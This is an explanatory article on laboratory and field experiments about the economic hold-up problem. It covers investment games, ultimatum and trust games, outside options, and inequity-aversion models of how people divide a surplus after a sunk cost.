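# Laboratory experiments on the hold-up problem: investment, fairness, promises and retaliation

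## The hold-up game and what self-interest predicts

The hold-up problem is a form of underinvestment studied in the economics of contracts and firms. It arises when one party makes an investment that gets most of its value from dealings with one particular partner, and the two agree on terms only after the money is spent. For example, an employee may learn skills that only one employer needs, or a manufacturer may build its equipment around a single customer's product. The partner can then take part of the return, because the investor would earn less by dealing with anyone else. An investor who foresees this invests too little, or nothing, even when investing would have left both sides better off.

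Since the early 1990s, economists have also put volunteers in this position in the laboratory. *Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation* (Yang, 2021) surveyed 26 such experiments and found underinvestment throughout, though less than the standard theory predicts. The theory's prediction is easiest to follow in a game with two players and three moves.

### The 60/100 game

In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson gave one player, the investor, the chance to pay 60 Swedish kronor (then about 8 US dollars) to create 100 kronor. If the investor paid, the other player, the proposer, offered a division of the 100 kronor. The investor then accepted or refused the offer, and if the investor refused, neither player got any of the 100 kronor.

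The total surplus is 100. Subtracting the cost of 60 leaves a net surplus of 40, the players' combined gain if the investment goes ahead. If the investor stays out, both earn 0. If the investor pays and accepts an offer of x, the investor ends with x − 60 and the proposer with 100 − x. If the investor pays and refuses the offer, the investor ends with −60 and the proposer with 0. An offer of 60 only repays the investor's cost, while an offer of 80 leaves each player 20 ahead, which economists call an equal net split.

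Suppose both players care only about their own money, and each knows this of the other. Their choices can then be predicted by backward induction, which starts at the last move. There the investor gets x − 60 by accepting the offer and −60 by rejecting it. The 60 is a sunk cost that neither choice can recover, so the investor does better to accept any offer above zero. The proposer, one move earlier, can work this out and has no reason to offer more than 1 krona. At the first move the investor foresees an offer of 1 and a loss of 59, and does not invest. Both players end with 0 and miss the net gain of 40 that the investment would have produced.

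Both players would have been better off with an offer of 80. Before the investment, the proposer would agree to it, since keeping 20 is better than getting 0. Once the investment is made, however, a self-interested proposer has no reason to offer more than one krona. A promise made in advance doesn't help, because the proposer would break it. Nor does a threat from the investor to refuse low offers, because a self-interested investor would not give up money to carry it out.

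Backward induction picks the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remain best replies at every point of the game. Suppose an investor plans to pay the 60 and refuse anything under 80, and a proposer plans to offer exactly 80. Neither gains by changing plans alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But they depend on the investor refusing 79 kronor if it were offered, and a player who cared only about money would take it. Subgame perfection rules out equilibria that rest on threats a player would not carry out. An investor who really would refuse 79 makes a credible threat, and much of the experimental work examines whether such people exist.

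### When the investor chooses how much to spend

Most real investments can vary in size. Suppose the investor can spend any amount I, and that spending I creates a total surplus of 20√I, so each further unit of spending adds less than the one before. The net surplus, 20√I − I, peaks where one more unit of spending adds one unit of total surplus, that is, where 10/√I = 1. The efficient investment is therefore 100, which yields a total surplus of 200 and a net surplus of 100.

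If the two instead bargain as equals afterwards, they halve the total. The investor still pays the whole cost but receives only 10√I, and so maximises 10√I − I. This gives 5/√I = 1, so the investor spends 25. Total surplus falls to 100 and net surplus to 75, even though neither party bargains harshly. Had the investor spent the efficient 100, half of the 200 total would only have repaid the cost.

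The loss grows as the investor's share shrinks:

| Investor's share of the total | Investment chosen | Total surplus | Net surplus | Investor's gain after cost | Partner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 75% | 56.25 | 150 | 93.75 | 56.25 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 50 | 43.75 | 6.25 | 37.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partner's column rises and then falls. A partner who can take three quarters of the total ends up with less than one who can take half, because the investor invests so much less. Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, found a similar result for a firm that invests and then bargains with a union over wages. He showed that without binding contracts, the firm invests less if the union has any power, and acts as though capital cost more than its purchase price. Beyond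 a critical level of power, the union is also worse off than it would be with binding contracts.

Even with equal bargaining power, a self-interested investor would not invest in the 60/100 game, because half of 100 is 50, which does not cover the cost of 60. If the cost were 45, the same investor would invest. An all-or-nothing game can therefore show no underinvestment where a game with adjustable spending would show some.

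### Why the parties do not simply sign a contract

The obvious remedy is to sign an agreement, before anyone spends, that the investor will pay 60 and receive 80. Che and Sákovics (2019), in *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question*, name two conditions that make the problem hard to escape. The investment is relationship-specific, meaning it creates more value with this partner than with anyone else. It is also not verifiable, so the parties cannot write a contract on it directly.

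An investment is verifiable only if it can be proved in court, so both parties may observe an investment that isn't verifiable. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, assumed that two managers each see what the other has invested. But the investment may be too complex to describe in a contract, or it may consist of effort that a court cannot confirm.

Watson and Wignall trace the first descriptions of the problem to Oliver Williamson's work in the 1970s and to Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. Klein and his co-authors gave the example of a printing press whose owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. This covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 in payments on the press, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the next publisher in line would pay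 at most $3,500, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000 a day. The first publisher can therefore push the rent down almost to $3,500 and still keep the press, so up to $2,000 a day of the owner's return is open to capture.

A fixed-rent lease sometimes prevents this. But as Klein and colleagues pointed out, the publisher can still plead that business is bad and ask for new terms, and the press owner can do the same by alleging breakdowns that are hard to disprove. Going to court takes time and money, and even a short delay is expensive for a newspaper, so either side may be able to hold up the other even when the contract is fully enforceable.

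The formal models came in the 1980s. Yang credits Grout with the version for employment and Jean Tirole with a similar one for dealings between firms, while Grossman and Hart built a model in which both sides invest. The best-known historical example is the claim that Fisher Body exploited its exclusive contract to supply car bodies to General Motors when demand jumped in the 1920s. The Economics Network uses it in a teaching case but describes it as sharply disputed. Clean cases are hard to find outside the laboratory because it is hard to know what the parties expected, or what they would have earned elsewhere. Experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter sets those amounts and can leave contracts out.

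### Four ways to divide the return

Laboratory versions of the game differ mainly in the bargaining that follows the investment, and the prediction changes with it.

In the 60/100 game the second stage is an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The proposer has all the formal advantage. Ellingsen and Robles (2000), in *Does Evolution Solve the Hold-up Problem?*, showed that in general, if money comes in a smallest unit, a self-interested investor in this kind of game invests no more than that unit.

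Other experimenters remove the right of refusal, so the proposer's division is final, as in the trust game. In the version that Berg and colleagues introduced in 1995, one player sends part of a participation fee to the other, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to send back. A self-interested recipient keeps everything, so a self-interested sender sends nothing. The two games hardly differ in theory, because the right to refuse is worth at most 1 krona to an investor who would never use it. The difference could be large for people who sometimes refuse bad offers.

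The Nash demand game puts the players on an equal footing, because both state their demands at the same time after the investment. If the demands fit within the total, each player gets what he or she asked for. If not, both get nothing and the investor loses the whole 60. Self-interest no longer predicts a single outcome. If the investor expects the proposer to demand 20, the investor's best reply is to demand 80, and the proposer's best reply to a demand of 80 is 20. The same holds for 70 and 30, 50 and 50, and any other pair that adds up to exactly 100. Investing is profitable whenever the investor's part of the pair exceeds 60. Ellingsen and Robles showed that subgame perfection is compatible with any level of investment in this game, from none to the efficient amount.

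They took this as a reason to doubt the standard theory more broadly. In the models of Grout and of Grossman and Hart, the parties divide the total surplus by a fixed formula, so the sunk cost cannot influence the shares and underinvestment follows from the set-up. Ignoring sunk costs makes sense for a person deciding alone, who usually has one best course left. But two people dividing 100 kronor have many efficient divisions to choose from, and the sunk cost might determine which one they settle on. A proposer who sees that the investor has paid 60 can reason that nobody would do so without expecting at least 60 back, and that demanding more than 40 is therefore likely to clash with the investor's demand. This reasoning, which game theorists call forward induction, requires the proposer to believe that the investor acted on a plan rather than by mistake, and it still leaves every division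 between 60:40 and 100:0 possible. Low investment in a demand game is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, since the players may only have failed to coordinate.

In alternating-offers bargaining, which Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, a player who refuses an offer makes the next one. Suppose each refusal shrinks the total by a tenth, the players may go on indefinitely, and the player making the first offer can secure v out of 100. The other player could refuse and make the next offer with a total of 90, which is worth 0.9v, and so will accept nothing less. This means v = 100 − 0.9v, so v is about 52.6, which leaves 47.4 for the other player. Neither amount covers an investment cost of 60. If each refusal shrinks the total by less, the split approaches half and half, and an investor who can choose how much to spend faces the calculation behind the 50% row of the table.

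Laboratory versions of the game cannot go on indefinitely. In some of the experiments Yang describes, all the players knew there was a limit of ten rounds. In others, the experimenter told them only that talks might break down after any round. The theoretical prediction is also less firm than the algebra suggests. Ellingsen and Robles cite a proof by van Damme, Selten and Winter that this game, too, has several subgame-perfect equilibria when money has a smallest unit, as it always does.

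The number of investors also varies. In some early experiments both players invested, so each could exploit the other. Later designs more often have a single investor, which, as Yang observes, makes it easier to tell the two players' motives apart.

### Why one round, between strangers, for money

The backward solution assumes that the players will never meet again. Outside the laboratory they often do, and a partner who takes everything may lose future business. Klein and colleagues saw this risk as a major reason why firms honour understandings that no court would enforce. Grossman and Hart set reputation aside by modelling the relationship as a one-off event. Reputation would also complicate an experiment in which the same pair played repeatedly, because a player might make a generous offer to encourage cooperation in the next round.

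Ellingsen and Johannesson therefore had each person play once. They seated the two groups of students in separate rooms, gave each student a number, and paired those whose numbers matched. The experimenters carried the decision forms back and forth, so nobody learned who their partner was. They also avoided the words "buyer" and "seller" with the students. In the version without messages, everyone received a participation fee of 100 kronor, so an investor who lost the full 60 still went home with 40. The stakes were modest, but a refusal cost real money.

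Ellingsen and Johannesson acknowledged that players cannot learn from a single round what the people in the other room are like. They may understand the rules and still not know whether their partner cares only about money. So a student who departs from the backward solution by paying the 60 may still be entirely selfish, and betting that the proposer is not. The proposer's offer is better evidence of motive, though even a generous offer may come from fear of refusal. A refusal is the least ambiguous of the three moves, because the investor has no later move to anticipate and gives up the money offered.

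## What people do without messages or contracts

Ellingsen and Johannesson ran the 60/100 game without messages or a contract, with undergraduates in business and economics at the Stockholm School of Economics as players. Of the 40 investors, 14 (35%) paid the 60 kronor, although backward induction predicts that none would.

The 14 proposers who then had 100 kronor to divide made very different offers. Four offered 80, the equal net split, and two offered 75. Three offered 10 and one offered nothing. The other four offers averaged 45. The mean of all 14 was 48.57, but most offers were far from it.

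Yang writes in her survey that almost half of the proposers in this experiment offered an equal net split. In the treatment without messages, 4 of 14 proposers (29%) did so, and including the two offers of 75 raises the share to 43%.

Investors accepted every offer above 10. They refused the offer of nothing and two of the three offers of 10. Only the two who refused 10 gave up any money, little more than a dollar each. Ellingsen and Johannesson take these two refusals as a strong sign that the investors wanted something besides money. Two refusals are weak evidence on their own, but the same behaviour is common in ultimatum games without any investment. Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* that proposers in those games offer 40–50% on average. Responders almost always accept such offers, but acceptance falls quickly towards zero for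 offers below 20%.

The offers of 75 and 80 are more unusual. Hardly anyone offers more than half in ordinary ultimatum games, so some of the Stockholm proposers evidently took the investor's cost into account. Fear of refusal may explain part of their generosity, although, as it turned out, investors would have accepted much less.

Investors needed 60 back to break even but received 47.14 on average, a loss of 12.86. They lost far less than the 59 that the theory predicts, but they would have done better by not investing. On average, they trusted the proposers more than the proposers' behaviour justified. With only 14 investors, the loss is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.126), so investing may have been closer to break-even than the average suggests, but nothing in the results indicates that it was profitable.

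If all 40 pairs had invested and agreed, they would have gained 1,600 kronor in total, but they gained only 260. Most of the shortfall, 1,040 kronor, arose because 26 investors did not invest. The other 300 came from the three refusals to agree on a division.

### Playing the game twenty times

Yang ran her own experiment with 48 students at Tilburg University, who played 20 rounds so that they had time to learn how strangers behave. In each round, the investor could keep 6 euros or give them up to create 10 euros for the pair to divide. The computer changed the pairs after every round, and Yang paid the players for one round chosen at random. Some players were paired within groups of only six, so the same two people met more than once.

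Investors chose to pay in 45% of rounds. The mean offer was 4.82 out of 10 euros, almost the same share as in Stockholm, and 73% of offers were below the 6 euros the investor had given up. Those who invested ended with 4.50 euros on average, less than the 6 euros they could have kept.

Despite this, the investment rate stayed between 40% and 60% throughout, and it was 43% in the last four rounds, when 80% of offers fell short of the cost. There are a few possible reasons. About one offer in four did cover the cost, so an investor's own experience could easily look better than the average. Some investors may also have been content to lose a little if their partner gained more. And because only one round in 20 counted, investing in any single round cost an expected 7.5 euro cents, so investors had little incentive to learn.

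Such persistence may not be typical. Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011) had anonymous strangers play a trust game with yes-or-no choices over many periods, with a new partner each time. A norm of trust and reciprocity was hard to sustain unless players could learn something about their partner's past behaviour.

### When the investor cannot refuse

In the trust game, the sender cannot reject what the recipient chooses to return. When Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe ran the game in 1995, both players started with $10. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, explains that the players played only once and in complete anonymity. This ruled out reputation, prior commitments and the threat of punishment as reasons to send money. *Reciprocal Motives* reports that 28 of the 32 senders still sent more than $1.

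A sender who passes on $5 turns it into $15 and needs $5 back to break even. The break-even share is one third, whatever the amount sent. A recipient who returns something, but less than a third, still leaves the sender worse off. Yang notes that quite a few recipients kept everything.

Many researchers have since repeated the experiment with other multipliers, in other places and with other kinds of participants. Johnson and Mislin combined these replications in a 2011 meta-study. When the amount sent is tripled, the sender breaks even if the recipient returns a third of the tripled amount, while the investor in the 60/100 game needs 60% of the total. Proposers in Stockholm offered just under half on average, and their investors lost money. Recipients who were no more generous, returning the same share of a tripled amount, would give their senders a profit of about 46%. The sender can also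 risk just $2 or $3, while the investor in the 60/100 game has to risk all 60 or nothing.

### When both players invest

The earliest experiments in Yang's survey are two by Steven Hackett, published in 1993 and 1994. In each of ten rounds, a buyer and a seller simultaneously chose how much to invest. A larger investment by the buyer raised the chance of a high surplus, and a larger investment by the seller raised the chance of a low production cost. The cost of investing rose with the square of the amount. The two then bargained by alternating offers. If they failed to agree, the buyer took the whole surplus and the seller bore the whole production cost. Either player could also veto the final result, leaving both with nothing from the deal.

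In Hackett's game, buyers and sellers both invested more on average than self-interest predicts, but less than would have been efficient. This is stronger evidence against the standard prediction than a similar finding in the 60/100 game, where the predicted investment is zero and confused or careless players can only raise the average. Each player in Hackett's game had some selfish reason to invest, so mistakes could move the average in either direction.

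Players most often agreed to split the surplus equally, but those who had invested more tended to receive more. This gives people a reason to invest, provided their partner can see how much they invested. *Is Relational Exchange Possible in the Absence of Reputations and Repeated Contact?* (Hackett 1994) compared players who could see each other's investments with players who could not. According to Yang, those who could see them invested eight to ten percentage points more.

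Sloof and colleagues found a different result in 2007 with a single investor. Hiding the investment from the partner led to more investment when the cost was intermediate or high, but made little difference when the cost was low. Under the standard theory, secrecy should have some benefit, because a partner who cannot see an investment cannot base a demand on it. But secrecy also prevents a well-meaning partner from rewarding the investor. Yang concludes that visibility helps when partners are inclined to be fair and the cost is low enough for a fair division to cover it.

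### When one player has a better offer elsewhere

Several experiments varied the players' outside options, meaning what they could earn by leaving the deal. In the standard theory of alternating offers, an outside option matters only if it is worth more than the player would get by staying, because otherwise the player has no reason to leave. If two players would normally split 100 equally, an option worth 30 should change nothing. A player with an option worth 60 will leave unless the other player offers at least as much, and economists call such an option binding.

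If the partner who did not invest can earn 60 elsewhere, that partner receives 60 from the deal whether the total is 100 or 110. When a little more investment raises the total from 100 to 110, the investor's part therefore rises from 40 to 50. The investor collects the whole return on the extra spending, whereas an equal split would give half of it to the partner. A partner with a good enough alternative should therefore make the investor more willing to spend. If the investor holds the option worth 60 instead, the investor receives 60 at either total and gains nothing by raising it.

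Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof tested these ideas in a series of experiments in which one player invested and the pair then bargained for up to ten rounds. In 2001 they gave the investor the outside option. When investors could walk out of the talks, they invested less as the option became more valuable, as the theory predicts. When they could not walk out and received the amount only if the talks failed, they invested more as it rose. The agreements were closer to splitting the difference, where each player gets what they would have had without a deal plus half of what remains. Under that rule, an investor with 30 to fall back on gets 65 out of 100, compared with 50 under the theory of outside options.

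The results fit the theory less well when the partner held the option. Experiments by the same researchers in 2003 and 2004 found that investment hardly varied with the option's value. What difference Yang reports was contrary to the theory, with partners behaving more opportunistically and investors spending less when the partner's option was high enough to bind. The theoretical benefit depends on the partner claiming the option's value and no more, but investors had little reason to count on that. In the 2003 experiment, most of the partners' first proposals gave the investor less than half the surplus.

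Partners also seem to care how an outside option came about. Morita and Servátka (2018) let investors spend money to improve their own outside option. When investors did so, partners offered less the larger the option was. When investors chose not to, partners offered more the larger it was. A self-interested partner would respond to the size of the option regardless of whether the investor had tried to gain an advantage.

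### The pattern across 26 experiments

Yang's survey covers 26 experiments published from 1993 to 2020. People played a single round in 11 of them and 100 rounds in one. Some partners exploited investors in every type of design, but average investment generally fell between the self-interested level and the efficient level. Partners usually offered something when they could have kept nearly everything, and larger investments tended to bring larger returns. The most favourable results came from Gantner and colleagues (2001), whose players both invested and mostly chose the efficient amount.

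The finding that investment lies between zero and full efficiency is imprecise, since it would hold at an investment rate of either 10% or 90%. Yang compared the experiments qualitatively because their designs differ too much for a meaningful average. For trust games, she also chose typical examples from a much larger literature. Results are closer together among games with one investor, an all-or-nothing choice and a single offer. The investment rate was 35% in Stockholm, 45% in Tilburg and around 40% in the no-contract treatment of Hoppe and Schmitz (2011).

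### A game in which backward induction predicts well

Some economists report results that fit the standard theory much better. *A simple economic teaching experiment on the hold-up problem* (Balkenborg, Kaplan and Miller, 2010) describes a classroom game in which the buyer can invest in equipment that is worth 1,500 but works with only one supplier. If the buyer invests, the supplier either keeps the old price or raises it by 750. After an increase, the buyer can pay the higher price or change supplier. Changing supplier makes the equipment useless and costs the old supplier 1,000 in lost business.

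The equipment costs 500 in the first part of the game and 1,000 in the second, so a buyer who pays the higher price gains 250 in the first part and loses 250 in the second. In both parts, a self-interested buyer pays the increase once the equipment is in place, so a self-interested supplier raises the price. A buyer who expects this should invest in the first part but not in the second.

The teaching case on The Economics Network presents the hold-up game as one where backward induction predicts well, unlike the ultimatum and trust games. Nine pairs of undergraduates, reshuffled every round, played each part of the game ten times. In the first part, 68 of the 90 plays ended exactly as predicted. In the second, buyers stayed out in 61 of the 90 plays.

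The counts only partly support that claim. Buyers in the second part still invested 29 times, or 32% of the time, which is close to the rate in Stockholm. The suppliers' behavior set this game apart, as they raised the price in 27 of those 29 cases. In 24 of those 27, the buyers then acted against their own interest by changing supplier, which turned a loss of 250 into a loss of 1,000.

Changing supplier also cost the buyer 750 in the first part, yet buyers did it after only 16 of 84 price increases. The main difference is that a buyer who gave in during the first part still made a profit. It may also matter that only some buyers invested in the second part, and they may have been the ones most willing to retaliate. According to the teaching case, buyers did not change supplier in every session.

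The suppliers did not anticipate the reaction. In the second part, raising the price lost them about 806 on average, while keeping the old price would have cost them nothing. A supplier who cared only about money and knew how these buyers would react would have left the price alone. The theory correctly predicted most of the investment decisions in this session, but its prediction for the last move was badly wrong.

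| | Ellingsen and Johannesson | Yang | Balkenborg and colleagues, second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Investment rate | 35% | 45% | 32% |
| Investments that ended in refusal or a change of supplier | 21% | 10% | 83% |
| Average result of investing rather than staying out, as a share of the total surplus | −13% | −15% | −55% |

The most obvious reason the suppliers were so much harsher than the Stockholm proposers is that they had no fair division to choose. In the second part, an equal split of the net surplus of 500 would give each side 250. But a supplier can only keep the old price and get nothing from the investment, or raise it, take 750 and leave the buyer with a loss. By contrast, a proposer in the 60/100 game can repay the investor, add a share of the gain, and still keep 20.

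The suppliers had also just played ten rounds in which raising the price earned them about 417 on average, so some may have kept doing so. The language of buyers, suppliers and prices may have encouraged commercial behaviour, whereas Ellingsen and Johannesson avoided such words. The game was a teaching exercise, and Balkenborg and colleagues mention no cash payments. Because the two games differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

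Experimenters had a similar disagreement over bargaining without investment. Güth and Kocher describe a 1985 experiment by Binmore and colleagues with two rounds of offers, in which refusing the first offer shrank the total by three quarters. Binmore and colleagues concluded that backward induction predicts reasonably well once players have a little experience, except in the one-round ultimatum game. In the many later experiments with shrinking totals, players hardly ever behaved as backward induction predicts.

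### Students, small stakes and real businesses

Almost all the participants in these experiments were students, but Fehr and List (2004) ran the same trust game with students and with chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee mills. The executives sent a larger share of their money and returned a larger share of any given amount they received. This suggests that student experiments may overstate the hold-up problem, although Yang cautions that the sums may have been too small for the executives to care about.

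The small sums in experiments with students are also a concern. The Stockholm investors had about 8 dollars at risk, and Yang's participants earned an average of 7.70 euros. Being generous or rejecting an insulting offer costs little when the sums are this small. A firm whose factory depends on one customer faces a very different decision because it has much more at stake.

Other features of the laboratory could bias the results either way. Business partners usually meet in person and more than once, which may make them more considerate than anonymous students. But firms often make decisions in groups or through agents. In experiments where one person divides a sum of money, people choose more selfishly when they can delegate the decision, because they feel less responsible.

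Field evidence is scarce, and the best of it comes from pen wholesalers in the Indian city of Chennai, who have little prospect of enforcing a deal in court. In Iyer and Schoar's *Contracting when enforcement is weak*, 46 trained shoppers made 494 visits to 107 wholesalers and ordered about 600 pens at a time. Roughly half the orders were for plain pens, which a wholesaler can easily sell to someone else. The rest were for pens printed with a company's logo, which are essentially worthless to anyone but the customer. Printing is therefore a relationship-specific investment, and the customer can hold up the wholesaler once the pens are printed.

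The wholesalers protected themselves only partly. They asked for 36% of the price in advance on printed pens and 12% on plain ones. The advance on printed pens covered about 40% of the production cost, so, based on the average figures, the wholesaler could lose roughly 1,650 rupees per order. They did not charge extra for this risk, since the higher price of printed pens reflected only the cost of printing. Iyer and Schoar think the advance works mainly by deterring customers who already expect to back out. A wholesaler who expected the remaining customers to renegotiate would need a much larger advance.

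The researchers then tested what happens when a customer does reopen the deal, by placing one more order with each of 75 wholesalers. On the delivery day the shopper telephoned, said that the client had cancelled, and asked for a discount of 30%, then 20%, 10% and 5%. An hour later the shopper called back and restored the original terms. Wholesalers gave way significantly more often on printed pens, as the theory predicts, and many accepted less than the pens cost to produce. But in 40% of the printed-pen cases they refused to negotiate or broke off the talks, although they had no other use for the pens.

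These refusals resemble those of the Stockholm investors who turned down 10 kronor, but they are harder to interpret because refusing may also have been good business. About 60% of customers in this market come back, and a wholesaler known for giving way can expect more such calls. Some wholesalers also returned the advance on plain pens after a customer backed out, which might reflect decency or concern for their reputation. Iyer and Schoar (2015) concluded in an earlier paper, *Ex Post (In) Efficient Negotiation and Breakdown of Trade*, that businesses are generally reluctant to hold each other up. They also found that many worthwhile renegotiations never take place because people are afraid of looking as though they are taking advantage.

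## Which division counts as fair after a cost is sunk

The Stockholm proposers who offered 80 of the 100 kronor divided the net surplus equally. An offer of 50 would have divided the total equally but left the investor with a loss of 10. A preference for equal outcomes therefore explains the offers of 80 only if we also know which outcomes people compare.

### Inequity aversion in the 60/100 game

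Economists often describe a taste for equality with a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. People in the model care about their own money but also dislike inequality, a preference called inequity aversion. A person who earns less than the other player loses α units of satisfaction for each krona of the gap, and a person who earns more loses β units. Neither α nor β is negative, and α is at least as large as β, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. For a selfish person, both are zero.

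Ellingsen and Johannesson applied this model to the 60/100 game. They assumed that players compare net payoffs, meaning what each has gained or lost once the investment cost is counted. Suppose the proposer offers s, which is no more than 80. Accepting leaves the investor 160 − 2s behind the proposer, and refusing leaves the investor 60 behind. The investor's satisfaction is therefore:

- after accepting: (s − 60) − α(160 − 2s)
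- after refusing: −60 − 60α

Accepting an offer of s is better for the investor than refusing it by s − α(100 − 2s), so the investor refuses offers below 100α/(1 + 2α). An investor with an α of 1 refuses anything under 33.3.

This threshold stays below 50 however large α is. An investor who accepts 50 loses 10 overall while the proposer gains 50, so the gap between them is 60, the same as after a refusal. Accepting therefore earns the investor 50 kronor without increasing the inequality. The size of the sunk cost does not affect the threshold, because a higher cost puts the investor further behind by the same amount whether they accept or refuse.

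Each krona added to the offer lowers the proposer's payoff by one and raises the other player's by one, so the gap between them narrows by two. A proposer with a β above 1/2 finds this worthwhile and raises the offer to 80, where the payoffs are equal. A proposer with a lower β offers only enough to make acceptance likely.

If the same proposer ignores the sunk cost, the gap is 100 − 2s, which reaches zero at s = 50. So a proposer who strongly dislikes being ahead can leave the investor with a profit of 20 or a loss of 10, depending only on whether the proposer counts the 60 kronor.

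### How many generous proposers an investor needs

Fehr and Schmidt used earlier experiments to estimate how common different values of α are. The table applies their estimates to the 60/100 game. The last column shows the lowest offer an investor would have to be sure of getting before paying the 60, if both players end with 0 when the investor doesn't pay.

| α | Share of people | Refuses offers below | Invests only if sure of at least |
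|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25 | 70 |
| 1 | 30% | 33.3 | 73.3 |
| 4 | 10% | 44.4 | 77.8 |

People who care more about equality refuse more offers, but they also need a better offer to invest. Their willingness to refuse can't protect the investment by itself, because a proposer who knows the investor's α, and whose own β is below 1/2, will offer just enough to be accepted, which is always less than 60.

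Investment in this model therefore depends on proposers with a β above 1/2. If they offer 80 and everyone else offers nothing, a selfish investor recovers the cost of 60 on average when 75% of proposers are of this type.

Ellingsen and Johannesson showed that the same limit holds in equilibrium, where the players' beliefs about each other are correct. If more than a quarter of proposers are selfish, nobody invests. A selfish proposer never offers more than the minimum the most inequity-averse investor would accept. That investor is no better off accepting the offer than refusing it, and so stops investing if there are too few generous proposers to make up for the whole loss. Selfish proposers can then lower their offers, and the next most inequity-averse investor faces the same problem. This continues until only selfish investors are left, and selfish proposers offer them nothing.

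Fehr and Schmidt estimate that 30% of people have a β of 0, 30% have a β of 0.25 and 40% have a β of 0.6. Only the last group would offer 80, and 40% is far short of the 75% needed for investment. The model therefore predicts no investment, like the theory it was meant to improve on, but 35% of the Stockholm investors did invest.

Ellingsen and Johannesson think the investors probably had mistaken expectations, though some may have invested for the enjoyment of playing or by error. The mistake need not have been large. If proposers believed that investors were a random sample of the people in the table, a selfish proposer would do best by offering 33.3, which nine investors in ten accept, and a proposer with a β of 0.25 would offer 44.4. Including the offers of 80, the average offer would be about 55. A selfish investor would then expect to lose about 5 kronor, so a little optimism would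 be enough to make investing look worthwhile.

The model predicts behavior after the investment more accurately. It predicts that 40% of proposers offer 80. In Stockholm 29% did, and about half offered at least 70. It also correctly predicts that nobody refuses 50 or more. It wrongly predicts that nobody offers an amount between 50 and 80, since two proposers offered 75. Ellingsen and Johannesson attribute this error to the model's assumption that every extra krona of inequality is equally unpleasant, which leads proposers in the model to choose one extreme or the other.

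They also estimated β from the offers in their own experiments. About 20% of proposers seemed not to mind being ahead at all, and about 30% minded enough to offer 80. They advise caution about these figures, which rest on strong assumptions and few observations. Still, the figures suggest that too few people are generous enough to make investing on these terms safe.

### Equal shares, equal gains and proportional shares

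A third idea of fairness is that people should receive a share in proportion to what they put in. In the 60/100 game, this rule would give the investor all 100 kronor, because the proposer contributed nothing. The rule is more realistic when both players invest, but then they have to decide how to measure a contribution.

For example, suppose Anna spends 40 on a joint project and each unit she spends produces 1.5. Ben spends 10, and each of his units produces 4. Anna's spending produces 60 and Ben's produces 40, so the total is 100 and the net surplus is 50. Four reasonable rules give four different results:

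| Rule | Anna receives | Ben receives | Anna's gain after cost | Ben's gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the total | 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Equal net split | 65 | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| In proportion to spending | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| In proportion to what the spending produced | 60 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Yang describes an experiment from Gantner, Güth and Königstein's *Equitable choices in bargaining games with joint production* (2001) in which two players invested in a joint surplus, but one player's units were worth more than the other's. Each player then stated a demand and the lowest amount he or she would accept, before learning who would be the proposer and who the responder. In the ultimatum version, the proposer received the amount demanded and the responder got the rest, as long as the rest was at least the responder's minimum. In the other version, both demands counted.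 If they added up to more than the surplus, the players' minimum amounts replaced them, and if those also added up to more than the surplus, both players got nothing.

Players who had contributed more of the investment claimed more of the surplus. But among players whose choices looked fair by some standard, Gantner and colleagues found three different standards. The standards differed on whether to divide the total or the net surplus, whether shares should reflect contributions, and whether the more productive player should contribute more.

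In Hackett's experiments, too, the larger investor tended to receive more. Yang reports that Hackett found strong evidence that players expected this and adjusted their investments accordingly.

Investment can depend heavily on which division rule people expect. In the earlier example where spending I creates 20√I, an investor who expects half the total spends 25. One who expects to recover the cost and then split the net surplus equally spends the efficient 100, because that amount maximizes the net surplus.

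Dividing a surplus in proportion to what each player spent can lead to too much investment, because spending more increases a player's share of the surplus as well as its size. When the same formula determines the surplus from two players' combined spending, self-interested players spend a total of 225 under this rule, although 100 would be efficient.

People seem to judge fairness by simple standards rather than complex calculations. Königstein's *Equity, Efficiency and Evolutionary Stability in Bargaining Games with Joint Production* compared several standards with what players did in ultimatum games that followed a production stage. Simple standards predicted behaviour better than complex ones, even where the complex ones made more economic sense. The most successful standard compared the quantity each player had put in with the return each received.

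### Disagreement and convenient standards

Two people who both want a fair division can still fail to agree if only one of them counts the sunk cost. If the investor in the 60/100 game demands 80, to halve the net surplus, and the partner demands 50, to halve the total, their demands add up to 130. That is more than the 100 available, so in a Nash demand game the deal fails. Yang reports that this happened in another experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson, in which both players stated demands after the investment. The equal net split was the most common demand, but some players asked for half the total, and some pairs failed to agree.

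The choice of fairness standard also lets people favour themselves. A proposer who wants to keep as much as possible can offer 50 and call it an equal split. The investor still loses money, but the offer is harder to object to than an offer of 10. Yang calls this "moral wiggle room" and notes that it weakens the protection investors get from other people's sense of fairness.

Bediou, Sacharin and colleagues (2012) found that, in an ultimatum game over a jointly produced sum, proposers who had produced less than half of it offered an equal split. Those who had produced more than half made offers between an equal split and one proportional to each player's contribution. Responders similarly preferred equality when they had produced little and proportional shares when they had produced a lot.

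The players who had produced more generally claimed less than a fully proportional share, so they seem to have given equality some weight and need not have been acting cynically. In most cases, responders accepted both equal and proportional offers and refused only those that were unfair by both standards, so a person can evidently prefer one rule and still accept another.

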